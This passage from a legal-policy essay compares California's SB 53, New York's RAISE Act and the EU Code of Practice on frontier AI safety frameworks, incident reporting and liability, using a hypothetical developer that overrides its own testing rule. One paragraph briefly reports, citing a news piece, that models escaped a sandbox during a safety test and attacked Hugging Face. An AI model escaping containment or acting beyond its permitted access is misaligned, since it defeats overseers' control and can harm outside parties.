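The full text of California's SB 53 is in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or have begun to. They must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, and review both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't specify the thresholds.

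When such a developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It also sends the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It may redact trade secrets and certain other sensitive information from what it publishes, but must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

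SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, but it has no similar requirement for an override. If Larkfield were large enough for the law to apply, it would have to publicly justify rewriting the 200-hour rule, but would not have to write a memo explaining why it had ignored the rule.

A developer that ignored the rule would still be breaking the law, and would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. That is little compared with the $60 million that Larkfield's chief executive thought the company would lose by waiting. The penalty also gives lawyers another reason to prefer vague frameworks, which are harder to violate because they require so little.

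SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly misread its framework might therefore have a defense for announcing that it had complied, but the text gives it no such defense for the breach itself.

The whistleblower protections may be the part most useful to a plaintiff, because they could help prove that someone senior enough knew about an override. Large developers must let employees who work on the most serious risks report dangers and violations anonymously. At least once a quarter, they must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A quarterly update might come too late for Larkfield's patient, because the attack happened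 only a month after the release.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, but AGORA's text provides that the law does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", so the patient could still bring her own claim and use Larkfield's published documents as evidence. The summaries sent to the state are exempt from public-records requests, but the exemption doesn't mention a plaintiff who requests copies from the company.

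SB 53's reporting rules have large gaps. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test during which the attack happened.

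#### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), closely follows SB 53, with the same requirement to justify changes, five-year rule for redacted documents and good-faith exception for statements.

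The most interesting difference is that developers must describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds and safeguards. This requirement could discourage the vaguest frameworks if the state enforces it. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services can also adopt rules requiring developers to report or publish more. A rule requiring developers to report each override and the reasons for it would fill the main gap in both states' laws.

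New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but it defines such incidents almost exactly as California does. Its shorter deadline would therefore probably have made no difference after the Hugging Face attack.

A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $3 million for a violation after its first, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Like California's law, the RAISE Act preserves existing rights and remedies, so an injured person could still sue under ordinary tort law.

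#### The European Union

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a written justification for an override. METR's framework template based on it, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), commits a developer to proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The developer also has to define at least one risk tier that its models have not yet reached. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report, which under the Code must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, identify conditions in which that reasoning would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed.

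A developer would probably write that the remaining risk was acceptable rather than that it was overriding a threshold. The report would still record what the developer had tested and how much margin for error it thought it had. The public might see only a summary, but an American plaintiff could ask for the developer's own copy in discovery.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The duties behind it come from the EU's AI Act, which also applies to companies that don't sign. The Commission said that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet fully carried out their commitments as acting in good faith. That period ended in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

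The Code gives injured people no right to sue, and the EU abandoned a proposed AI liability directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. A revised directive on defective products, which covers software, applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It allows a court to presume a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. It doesn't provide for punitive damages, so a European plaintiff can benefit from a missing record without proving what executives believed.

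### Shielding honest analysis

Several proposals would make records less dangerous to the companies that write them. Viscusi wants legal protection for companies that analyze risk using the federal government's methods and the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. If the analysis shows that a safety feature would cost more than it was worth, the company could present it at trial, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. The company would lose this protection if it left out a feature that the analysis favored.

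This would remove the penalty for careful analysis that Viscusi found in his jury experiments, but it could seriously disadvantage injured people. Suppose a similar rule covered AI, and Larkfield's chief executive wrote the memo that set $60 million in lost sales against a 1.8 percent chance of $100 million in harm. Waiting would fail the test at any probability below 60 percent ($60 million ÷ $100 million), so the patient could not introduce the memo. Part of the $60 million might not count under federal methods, but the government publishes no figure for the chance that a criminal will misuse a new model, so Larkfield would still have to supply its own.

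Viscusi also suggests a stronger version: companies could file their analyses with the Department of Transportation for approval. If an analysis met government standards and the company had adopted every design that passed the test, the company would have a defense against negligence claims. The patient could lose her compensation as well as punitive damages. In return, someone outside the company would have checked the figures, perhaps before anyone was hurt.

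A narrower shield could copy California's rule for hospitals, which keeps the records of committees that review doctors' work out of discovery but still lets patients get their own medical charts. A similar rule for AI could protect a safety team's internal debate while leaving test results and the final decision open to plaintiffs. Larkfield's patient could still prove that the filter had failed in nine hours. But she might lose the head of testing's written objection, which could be her best proof that the chief executive understood the danger. This shield would therefore weaken claims for punitive damages much more than claims for compensation.

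Ramakrishnan suggests penalizing developers that fail to look for harms, rather than shielding what they find. A developer that loses a tort case would pay extra under one of his proposals if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, and under another if it had not hired competent, independent evaluators. Officers and directors who had failed to hire such evaluators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. Injured people would lose no evidence under these proposals and could receive some of the extra money.

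The right amount of extra damages for skipping a test is hard to choose. Suppose the patient will win compensation whether or not Larkfield tests its model, and any punitive award will be $40 million. If a recorded test result raises her chance of winning that award from 10 to 60 percent, running the test and then ignoring the result adds $20 million to what Larkfield can expect to pay (0.5 × $40 million). Larkfield would therefore still save money by skipping the test if the extra damages were $5 million, but not if they were $25 million. It could also avoid both the punitive award and the extra damages by running the test and waiting for the new filter.

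Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would fully remove the incentive to avoid bad news. A penalty that depends on a successful lawsuit takes effect only after someone is hurt and can prove what caused the injury. He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate the risks of their models, and to give government officials or independent firms the power to check that they have done so properly.
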